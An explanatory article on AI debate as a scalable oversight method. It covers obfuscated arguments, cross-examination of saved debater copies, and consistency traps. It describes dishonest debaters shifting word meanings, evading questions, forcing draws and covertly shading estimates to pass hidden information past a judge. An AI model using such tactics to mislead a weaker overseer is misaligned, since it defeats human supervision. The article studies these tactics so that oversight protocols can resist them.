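# Why cross-examination fails in AI debate when a dishonest debater cannot locate its own flaw

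## Debate between AI systems and two kinds of false argument

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who picks the better answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The winner of each debate receives a reward. If the method works, a system that debates a copy of itself many times should learn that true answers win. A later rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question saved copies of its opponent and quote their answers to the judge.

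Debate is meant to help people judge answers that they can't easily check themselves. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup*, their account of experiments they ran at OpenAI in 2019, that a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look rewards lazy and incorrect answers. A second physicist, paid to expose the first one's errors, makes the layperson's job easier. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the whole document, but if a second system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and decide whether they defeat the purpose of the contract.

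Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum. In training, both debaters may choose which answer to defend, and they may choose the same one. Researchers testing the game usually assign the sides instead, with the honest debater defending the correct answer and the dishonest debater defending a worse one. The judge can also be a machine. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a strong model learns from the verdicts of a weaker language model that stays fixed during training.

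Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement would have chosen Bali, and one who stopped a statement later would have chosen Alaska, so the judge's sense of having heard enough is unreliable. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind.

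### From a large dispute to one small step

The complete case for an answer forms an argument tree, in which each claim rests on subclaims, down to steps that the judge can check. The tree can be far too large for anyone to read, so the debaters use recursion. They choose one disputed subclaim as the subject of the next round and repeat this each round, following a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. The debaters in the vacation debate therefore don't list every fact about Alaska and Bali.

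Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about software might go. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to one step, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), and says that the library does not behave as the first debater assumes. The first cites the documentation, and the second answers that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the program.

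A debate about counting primes narrows in the same way. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below 2<sup>n</sup>. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For n = 20, the range holds about a million numbers, but the judge only has to follow twenty rounds of addition and subtraction and test one number. If Alice told the truth at every split, Bob has no false count to pick.

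This depends on Bob picking the right half. Irving and colleagues state the underlying premise as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treat it as a question for experiment. Barnes and colleagues say more concretely that the honest debater must be able to focus on the part of the dishonest argument that contains the flaw. The judge cannot do this for the debaters. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Elizabeth Barnes described a listener who hears two physicists discuss a problem he or she does not understand, each saying that the other has made a mistake. The listener does not know which accusation to pursue, but the physicists do, and the rules of debate are an attempt to use their knowledge.

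The premise also implies that the judge should accept an argument if a capable opponent had every reason to expose a flaw in it and exposed none. This inference is reasonable only when the opponent would have found any flaw that existed.

Some recent evidence suggests that lay judges can learn from a dispute between experts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of a strong language model. Hearing from a single advocate did not improve accuracy. The improvement from debate is modest, since random guessing would get half of these two-way choices right. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so the experiment provides little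 evidence about whether an honest debater can find a flaw deep inside a large argument tree.

### Liars who know where the flaw is

In the OpenAI experiments, people who knew physics stood in for the AI systems. They debated short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts, and the judges knew much less physics than the debaters. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often kept the judge's attention away from the weak part of the argument. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to know what "density varying" meant and asked a new question to take back control of the conversation.

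Vague wording served the same purpose. One debater argued that as air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but a spill does not follow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the challenge. In the general tactic, which Shah and colleagues call path-dependent lying, a debater treats a statement as true on one path through the argument tree and as false on another.

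This kind of evasion makes judging harder. The dishonest debater knows where the flaw is and avoids it, and the honest debater can often see it too but has no way to make the judge look there. Barnes and colleagues therefore changed the rules. They first required explicit recursion on a named claim, then added cross-examination to counter shifting meanings.

### Obfuscated arguments

A different problem turned up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe seemed to have a higher pressure and should send the water further. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could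 not find the error. The dishonest side did not know where the error was either, since Barnes was writing both parts.

Barnes and colleagues considered letting the honest side win on the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler, but were reluctant. The judge would then have to weigh one whole argument against another in a subject the judge does not understand, and recursion was supposed to make that unnecessary.

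In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, gave the problem its name and a definition. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three conditions hold:

1. A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that no naive way of going through it is likely to turn up a flaw.
3. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

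Each condition rules out one way to expose the flaw. If there were many flaws, the honest debater could challenge steps at random and soon hit one. If the tree were small, the debaters could write all of it out for checking. If the honest debater knew where the flaw was, recursion would lead straight to it. When all three conditions hold, the honest debater can do no better than guess. In a tree that splits in two at each of twenty levels, with one false step at the bottom, a debater who guesses at every fork has about a one in a million chance of reaching the false step. If the guesses lead to any other step at the bottom, the dishonest debater is defending a true claim there.

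Honest arguments can also be long and intricate, and can also fail if any one of many steps fails, so the judge cannot simply distrust every argument of this kind. A dishonest opponent can therefore claim that a sound argument contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge hears one debater say that a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument and the other say that it is too likely. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

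Barnes and Christiano add that the judge's difficulty remains only if the honest debater cannot show that a real flaw would have been found by now. Sometimes an expert can show this, for instance when mistakes in that kind of argument are easy to spot. In other cases the expert's suspicion comes from having seen many similar problems, and the expert has no step-by-step argument to give the judge.

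The logic of such arguments is more certain than how often a liar can use them. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying, and they describe a general recipe. But Barnes told Filan that the group had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had built and looked over a number of examples, and she did not think others should necessarily be convinced.

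### Bounded debaters, completeness and soundness

Obfuscated arguments were not a problem in the early theory of debate because it assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend this result to NEXP, the class of questions whose correct answers may need exponentially long proofs. A debater with unlimited computing power can read all of such a proof and find any flaw in it.

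Every real debater is bounded, meaning its computing power is limited. In the prime-counting game, Bob must know something about the true counts to say which half of the range has a false count. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, a 31-digit number. A bounded Bob might learn from another source that Alice's total is wrong and still not know which half to challenge.

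Nobody in the field expected to build debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough power to verify. They came to think researchers had been too optimistic in hoping that trained systems would have clever internal shortcuts and could use debate to unpack the relevant parts for the judge.

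The theory of proofs supplies two standards for the rules of a debate. The rules are complete if honest play can win for a true claim, whatever the opponent does, and sound if honest play can defeat a false claim. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent fails to exhibit a flaw, an obfuscated argument wins and the rules are not sound. The rules are not complete if the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it has a flaw somewhere, because any long, true argument then loses to a bluff. Calling a draw does not solve the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and Barnes told Filan that draws worried her as much as losses, because a method that keeps producing them is unusable.

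Later protocols give up some completeness to keep soundness. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the debater who made the argument must point to a probability that is wrong. If neither side can locate a flaw, the argument fails. Some correct arguments also fail because they are delicate, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of their subclaims would overturn the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of less delicate arguments with a guarantee for each individual question, where the earlier protocol gave one only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the judge's answers and not how the judge reaches them. Large, delicate arguments,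 in which a few hidden flaws do the most harm, remain an unsolved problem.

Cross-examination tries to find the flaw in an argument by questioning the debater who made it. If the debater is steering the judge away from a step it knows is false, the right question might expose that step. A debater with an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false but has no more idea than its opponent which step fails, so it cannot reveal the flaw's location under questioning.

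## How questions to saved copies force a debater to commit

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination because ambiguous wording became a serious problem once their debates used recursion. When a round concerns a single claim, the exact meaning of that claim can decide the debate. Their debaters had 250 characters for each argument, which left little room to explain an unfamiliar concept to a judge. Separating a claim from a larger argument also removes the context that would have shown what its words meant.

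### One claim with two meanings

Suppose the dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y. It makes an ambiguous claim, X, and argues as follows:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. So Y is true.

X can reasonably mean either X<sub>1</sub>, a weaker claim that is true but does not imply Y, or X<sub>2</sub>, a stronger claim that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges line 1, the dishonest debater claims to have meant X<sub>1</sub>, and if the honest debater challenges line 2, the dishonest debater claims to have meant X<sub>2</sub>. The next round deals only with the challenged line, so the judge sees a good defence of that line and has no reason to notice that the other line needs a different meaning. Barnes and colleagues compare the tactic to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest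 one that is easier to defend.

Without cross-examination, the honest debater can ask what X means before choosing a line to challenge, or explain to the judge that the meaning its opponent now gives X would make the other line false. Both use up the judge's limited attention, and the explanation is hard to follow. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would have to say that its opponent earlier relied on an increase in the total amount of displaced water, and is now defending only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. Barnes and colleagues thought such an explanation might sometimes work, but they did not find it reliable, and they expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement. The judge also could not rule against every debater who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters do it too.

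A single plain question might be enough if X had only two possible meanings, but "the displacement due to the iceberg" has many more. "The iceberg" may or may not include the air bubble. "Displacement" may refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and "weight" can mean mass times gravity or that force minus the small buoyant force from the surrounding air. The phrase could also include displaced air. Whether a sentence about the iceberg is true can depend on any of these choices. If the judge will not read enough text to rule out all the meanings but one, the dishonest debater always has at least two left.

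Barnes and colleagues also describe a mathematical version, in which a computation runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps and uses so much memory that the judge could not read even a single snapshot of it. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the memory's contents at the beginning, middle and end. If the descriptions were exact, the honest debater could keep halving the dispute until it reached a single wrong step, as in the prime-counting debate. But a description short enough for the judge fits a huge number of possible memory contents. After a couple of rounds, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Many versions of the middle may fit the beginning and many may fit the end, even if no version fits both. The dishonest debater can then defend whichever half the honest debater attacks, just as it could defend either line of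 the argument about X.

### The rules of 2020

Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted the debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, and then to argue only by pointing to claims on their lists. This was unworkable because the tree of possible claims was too large and an opponent would look for a question that the list did not cover. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested putting the question to an earlier copy of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. The debaters then don't have to write out their lists, because an opponent can find out any entry by asking the copy.

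Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020, each debater supports its position with two to four claims, and then both debaters may object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine its opponent:

1. The questioner picks something that the opponent wrote earlier. It can be a claim, an objection or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
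2. The questioner writes a question of at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the opponent, restored to its state directly after it wrote the chosen text, answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of the questioner's argument, with a note of who was answering.

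The judge does not watch the questioning, and the transcript gains at most 400 characters whether a debater tries a question once or ten times, so ten attempts take no more of the judge's time than one. The copies cannot communicate with each other, so they cannot agree on a story. A debater who gets a vague answer can ask what it meant, because earlier answers are open to questions too.

Each copy remembers the debate up to and including the statement in question. It has not seen the objections that followed and does not know which claim the next round was about. In a later summary of the rule, Barnes and Christiano say that the system saves a copy whenever a debater makes a statement, and they stress that the copy does not know which branch of the argument the debate later followed.

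### Why the copy must not know what came later

If the honest debater questioned the current opponent during the later round, the opponent would know whether line 1 or line 2 was under attack and would give whichever meaning of X helped it. A copy saved before the challenge lacks that information. If the copy answers X<sub>1</sub>, the honest debater can challenge line 2, and if it answers X<sub>2</sub>, line 1.

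Barnes, explaining the idea to Filan, defined a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. An author who had a settled meaning in mind can answer easily, but one who left the meaning open in order to choose later has to pick one now or answer at random. Random answers will contradict each other if the questioner asks often enough.

The honest debater needs to know the answer before it chooses a line to challenge. It can ask first, but Barnes and her colleagues also expected it to predict the answer, because both debaters would be copies of the same model. One reader of the writeup objected that two copies might not know the same things during a debate, since each might spend all its effort on its own side. Barnes's version, however, assumes that the debaters share activations, the intermediate results of the model's computation, so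 each has access to what the other is working out. Debaters built from different models would have to rely on asking.

### The primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a debate about counting. The honest debater says correctly that there are eight primes up to 20. The dishonest debater says there are nine, and supports this by claiming that there are five up to 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The honest debater objects, and the next round is about the number of primes up to 10.

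To defend its count of five, the dishonest debater splits the range again. It says there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two primes "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Are there two? | Do the two counts add up to the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10, including 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because both counts include 5 |
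| Above 5, up to and including 10 | 7 | No | Yes, if both counts are correct |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. If the honest debater objected to the count straight away, the dishonest debater could point to the primes 5 and 7. If the honest debater objected to the addition, the dishonest debater could say that 5 belongs only to the lower range.

So the honest debater cross-examines before it objects. It asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and less than or equal to 10. The honest debater now knows that the addition is correct and the count is false, so it objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. In the last round, the judge reads the claim, the objection and the quoted definition. The judge only has to test the numbers from 6 to 10, and the dishonest debater can't include 5 without contradicting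 the quotation. If the copy had included 5 in the range, the honest debater would have accepted the count and objected that the two numbers do not add up to the total.

### The displacement of an iceberg

In the iceberg argument, the judge cannot settle the matter by checking a few numbers. The dishonest debater predicts a spill because the ice displaces more water after the iceberg loses its trapped air. The ice does displace more, because the iceberg settles lower and ice takes up space below the waterline that the air used to take up. But the total displacement of ice and air stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the trapped air weighs almost nothing.

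Barnes and colleagues suggest asking whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the underwater volume of the ice and the air together, or of the ice alone. They work through three possible outcomes.

If the copies usually answer that it means only the ice, the honest debater can quote at least one such answer. The honest debater then accepts that the displacement of the ice increases but disputes the conclusion, because water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the dishonest debater has made no claim about the total.

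If the copies usually answer that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the earlier claim that the iceberg sinks lower. Under that definition the claim is false, because the air leaves the water instead of sinking further into it.

The copies may also refuse to answer, or say that neither description is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address their objection. If they still don't answer clearly, it can quote one of the replies to show the judge that its opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues only say they hope this works, whereas they think the honest debater should win reliably in the other two outcomes. A judge who doesn't know the physics may find it hard to tell an evasive reply from a fair complaint about a badly worded question, especially when a phrase has as many meanings as this one.

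### Commit or contradict

Barnes and colleagues conclude from such cases that cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to choose between two losing strategies. If it commits to all the details of its argument ahead of time, the honest debater can focus on the flaw. If it answers questions inconsistently, the honest debater can show the inconsistency to the judge.

The same reasoning applies to the long computation. Nobody can write out the full memory for the judge, but the honest debater can ask a copy from the start of the debate about any single bit. Suppose the dishonest debater has definite contents in mind for every moment and usually answers accordingly. The honest debater can then choose which half to challenge as if it had a complete record, until the dispute comes down to one wrong step that involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater reports the bits it had in mind,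 the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater can ask copies from the start about that bit and quote an answer that contradicts the new value. Cross-examination therefore removes the ambiguity that kept the original game from going beyond PSPACE.

A contradiction counts for so much because Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater caught lying should therefore lose, and the judge can take as true any claim that both debaters accept. In a real debate both sides might be lying, but Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty will still be the best strategy if judges who make this assumption prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. They are less sure about the effect on training, because a system rewarded only for complete honesty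 may never discover that being a little less dishonest is an improvement.

A debater might try to avoid the dilemma by saying nothing definite. Asked whether it agrees with some claim C, it could reply that C is framed in the wrong way and isn't really true or false. Barnes and colleagues answer that it then can't use C later, because its opponent would quote the reply. To win, it has to say something specific at some point, and its opponent can question copies about that. Besides catching lies, debaters can ask each other about many claims early on to build up a stock that both accept. Still, Barnes and colleagues call their argument about the harder kinds of ambiguity "hand-wavy". They had found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

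To expose a contradiction, the honest debater needs two conflicting answers. To beat an opponent who commits to fixed meanings, it has to find the flaw in the argument, and the dilemma assumes it can. This is easy in the prime and iceberg examples, because the honest debater knows from the start which step fails under each meaning. But in an obfuscated argument, the honest debater may be unable to find the false step even when every word has one fixed meaning. Barnes and colleagues had already listed this problem among their concerns.

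Later theory deals with the premise either by limiting the questions under debate or by assuming the premise outright. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that earlier work left open whether limits on computing power would help the dishonest side. In their own protocols, an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent with unlimited power. These protocols require debaters to be able to produce a full chain of reasoning that solves the problem and that people could check step by step if they had enough time. A debater that can do this can compare its own correct steps with its opponent's.

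*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. This procedure has no saved copies and no questions about meaning. It also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the one looking for the error always finds it.

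### Substitutes for copying people

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues looked for rules that would give their human debaters roughly the same incentives.

Backtracking is one substitute for questioning a saved copy. Suppose Alice asks Bob what he meant by a statement in round two, and his answer surprises her. She may suspect that he has adapted it to what happened since. The debate returns to round two, Bob confirms how he will answer the question, and they replay everything from there. Alice can now make different moves, knowing his answer. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater has been able to predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as both committing to their answers at the start.

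Backtracking depends on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back to an earlier round so that it never ends. Even sincere debaters may surprise each other often, so Barnes and Christiano ask debaters to tell each other as much as possible in advance about how they intend to answer.

Debating in teams of two relies less on good faith. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside the room. Both debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice thinks Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement she asked about, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers without knowing who gave which. If Alice's partner correctly identifies Bob's partner's answer, Alice's team wins.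 If Bob has changed his answer to suit the later rounds, it should differ from his partner's in a predictable way, and Alice's partner should be able to tell the two apart more often than by chance.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, and readers soon found a weakness. A blind guess between two answers is right half the time, so a team that thinks it has less than an even chance of persuading the judge should make a challenge, whether or not it suspects anything. One reader proposed yes-or-no questions instead, with Alice winning immediately if Bob and his partner disagree. The same reader saw that Alice could then ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well answer it differently.

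By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler team rule without guessing. When a question comes up, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers it. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean, because a teammate will have to speak for them. But the teammate is a different person with their own understanding of the physics. If the answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the debater may have changed their story or just left poor notes.

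## Catching contradictions by asking many copies

A debater can change its story many times without contradicting itself. One reader of the writeup by Barnes and colleagues compared this to a guessing game in which a player claims to have a word in mind and the others ask questions about it. A cheat never chooses a word and answers each question in whatever way leaves the most words open, so every answer fits the ones before it. But if saved copies of the cheat each had to name the word straight away, they would probably name different words.

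In a consistency trap, the questioner asks several copies the same question, or linked questions, and looks for answers that cannot all be true. For example, the questioner might ask one copy how many primes there are up to 5, another how many there are from 6 to 10, and a third how many there are up to 10. The first two answers should add up to the third.

### The arithmetic of repeated questions

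Suppose the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate has told the judge that "the iceberg" means only the ice. The honest debater asks a copy, saved when its opponent first used the phrase, whether the iceberg includes the trapped air. Say that each copy answers yes with probability p, independently of the others. One copy then fails to contradict the debater with probability 1 − p, and n copies all fail to with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one contradiction is therefore

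1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If the copies choose between the two meanings as if by tossing a coin, p is 1/2. Ten questions then produce a contradiction with probability 1 − 1/1024, or about 99.9%.

| Chance that one copy contradicts the debater | Chance of a contradiction in ten questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |

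The dishonest debater does best when its copies split evenly between the two meanings, although the lower rows might suggest that they should lean heavily towards one. Suppose 98% of them say that the iceberg means only the ice. The honest debater can then challenge the step that fails under that meaning, which is the inference that water will spill. To defend that step, the dishonest debater has to say that the iceberg includes the air, and 98% of its copies contradict it. With two possible meanings, the honest debater can always raise p to at least one half by challenging whatever step fails under the copies' more common answer.

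Having more meanings to choose from doesn't help a dishonest debater. If its copies split their answers evenly among ten mutually exclusive meanings, nine out of ten copies will contradict whichever meaning the debater later adopts.

If the dishonest debater hasn't yet told the judge what it means, the honest debater needs two copies that disagree. If each copy is equally likely to give either of two answers, ten copies produce both answers 99.8% of the time. But under the 2020 rules, each cross-examination adds only one question and one answer to the transcript, so the honest debater needs two turns to quote two conflicting replies, compared with one turn to quote a reply that conflicts with something the judge has already read.

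The formula needs some randomness in the answers. If developers set a model to always give its most likely answer, all ten copies reply alike and the questioner learns nothing new from the last nine. The dishonest debater has then committed to one answer, and the honest debater can go straight to the step that fails.

### False alarms against honest debaters

The dishonest debater can also question copies of the honest debater. These copies may word things differently, round a number differently or misread a question. Suppose this makes 2% of their answers look like contradictions. Ten answers then include at least one apparent contradiction 18% of the time. If the dishonest debater asks ten copies each of five different questions, the chance rises to 64%.

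The 2% is only an assumption, but it shows a drawback of letting the questioner choose which answer the judge sees. Repeating the question catches more liars, but it also makes a quoted contradiction weaker evidence. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the debater is as likely to be honest as not, and that dishonest copies contradict the record half the time and honest ones 2% of the time. If the questioner asks once and gets a contradiction, the judge should be about 96% sure that the debater is dishonest. If the questioner asks ten times and quotes a contradiction, the judge should be only about 85% sure.

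Telling the judge that a debater caught lying should lose is safe only if honest debaters very rarely look like liars. One remedy would be to also tell the judge how many of the ten copies gave the quoted answer. If the judge ignored any contradiction that fewer than two of the ten copies produced, the false alarm rate in this example would fall from 18% to 1.6%, and the judge would still catch 98.9% of the dishonest debaters whose copies split evenly.

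Someone also has to decide which differences between the copies' answers matter. In a discussion of the version for human teams, one reader pointed out that "dog" and "canine" should count as the same answer in most debates, but not all. Comparing the words mechanically would produce many false alarms, and a person judging case by case would have to understand the argument. Asking the copy that gave the odd answer a follow-up question would often clear up the confusion, but the dishonest debater has no reason to ask one.

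Some discrepancies are too small to notice in a single answer. In a protocol from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debaters estimate how people would judge each step of a long task. In the paper's example, a review of research on caffeine and learning, one debater leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the other debater disputes the estimate, people rate the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

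When estimates only have to be "close enough", a debater can shade them slightly in every round and still win, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The correct answer also wins, but the shading can carry information about something the judge never asked about, and the total amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues add a check for discrepancies that persist over a moving window of rounds, since random errors tend to cancel over many rounds and a steady bias does not. The check narrows the range of biases that can go undetected, but it gives the judge more work.

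### Evasive answers and obscure questions

A copy that answers evasively can't contradict the debater. If nine copies in ten answer "it depends" and the rest split evenly between two meanings, each copy has only a 5% chance of contradicting the debater, so ten questions produce at least one contradiction about 40% of the time. The honest debater can also quote one of the roughly nine evasive replies, but this is less decisive than a plain contradiction because the judge may blame the question.

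Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay a debate, create confusion or force a draw. They planned to look for such strategies in practice and then change the rules to remove them.

Yes-or-no questions leave less room for evasion, but another reader noticed that teammates who answer "yes" to everything will never disagree. The questioner could ask one of them whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog, so that two yeses conflict. This only works for questions that are easy to reverse. A further reply was that the questioner can word a question so that "yes" helps their own side, since they can also use the answers in their argument.

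Honest copies of a debater can disagree about obscure questions, just as honest teammates can. Readers gave the example of more sophisticated versions of the old puzzle about a tree falling in a forest. "Are viruses alive?" might also divide the copies, because the answer depends on a definition that nobody has supplied. If 30% of an honest debater's copies disagree with what it has said, ten questions will almost certainly turn up an apparent contradiction.

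Judges could ignore contradictions on irrelevant points, but then a debater caught contradicting itself on a relevant point has an incentive to call it irrelevant, as one reader predicted debaters would. Debate is meant for judges who don't know the subject well enough to tell whether the point is relevant.

### Copies that cannot agree in secret

The dishonest debater's copies would avoid being caught if they could choose a meaning at random and all choose the same one, because they would never contradict each other and the honest debater couldn't predict which step to challenge. They can't do this, for a reason that also makes the game unstable.

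Barnes and colleagues illustrate the problem using a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Teammates must play the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate without the other team seeing.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player's best strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. If teammates here do this independently, their moves match only one time in three. They could instead reason their way to a definite move, such as rock, but their opponents think exactly as they do and can predict this and play paper. The first team would then prefer scissors, the second would prefer rock, and so on. This game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of team strategies that neither side would want to change.

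The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) describe how an ordinary team gets around this. The team writes several plans, seals each in an envelope and picks an envelope at random just before the game. The players can also do this without talking, by using a shared signal, such as the time on a clock, to generate the same random number. In the game with copies, the other team would read the same clock and generate the same number. A debater's copies have no signal that only their own team can see.

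An honest debater doesn't need to be unpredictable, because its copies can agree by all reporting what it meant. The trap works because any way a dishonest debater gets its copies to agree also lets its opponent predict them. Barnes and colleagues worried that in training, where debaters improve by playing against each other, a dishonest debater might keep changing strategies without settling on one, which they thought could lead to strange or unstable behaviour. They believed the game has no equilibrium, but they offered the team example only as a simple illustration and did not work out how a real training run would go.

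### A computation too long to read

The trap has its greatest effect in theory, on the computation of 2<sup>n</sup> steps whose memory is too large for the judge to read. For n = 40, that is more than a trillion steps.

The dishonest debater's vague descriptions of the memory cause little trouble in the first round. Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one middle state follows from the start and exactly one leads to the claimed end. These two states must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater can ask for that bit and learn which half of the computation is false. In later rounds, no single bit is enough to show which half is false.

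Copies of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate solve this problem, because the honest debater can ask them for any bit of the memory at any step. The question is short even when the memory is huge. At n = 40, the honest debater can name any step with a number of at most thirteen digits. Whatever the dishonest debater's strategy, its copies answer 0 with some probability and 1 with some probability. The more common answers for every bit at every step form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down and the dishonest debater may never have thought about most of it.

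This record is an implicit commitment. It starts with the right input, because the judge could directly see a wrong one, but ends with the wrong result. So at least one step must not follow from the step before it.

A small example shows how the search finds that step. A program reads the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 in order and keeps one bit of memory. The bit starts at 0 and flips only when the program reads a 1. After eight steps the bit should be 0, but the dishonest debater claims it is 1.

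| Step | Digit read | Correct bit | Majority answer of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The honest debater first looks at step 4, where the majority answer is correct. The final answer is wrong, so there must be a mistake in the second half. The majority answer at step 6 is also wrong, which puts a mistake between steps 4 and 6. At step 5 it is correct, so after three rounds the debate has narrowed to the move from step 5 to step 6.

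The judge asks what the bit was at these two steps. If the dishonest debater gives the majority answers, 1 and then 0, the judge can see the mistake, because the program read a 0 and the bit should have stayed the same. The dishonest debater might instead say that the bit was 0 at step 5, which would make the move look right. But the honest debater can ask copies from the start of the debate about step 5, and at least half of them will answer 1. If it asks ten copies, at least one will contradict the dishonest debater at least 99.9% of the time. Changing the answer for step 6 fails for the same reason.

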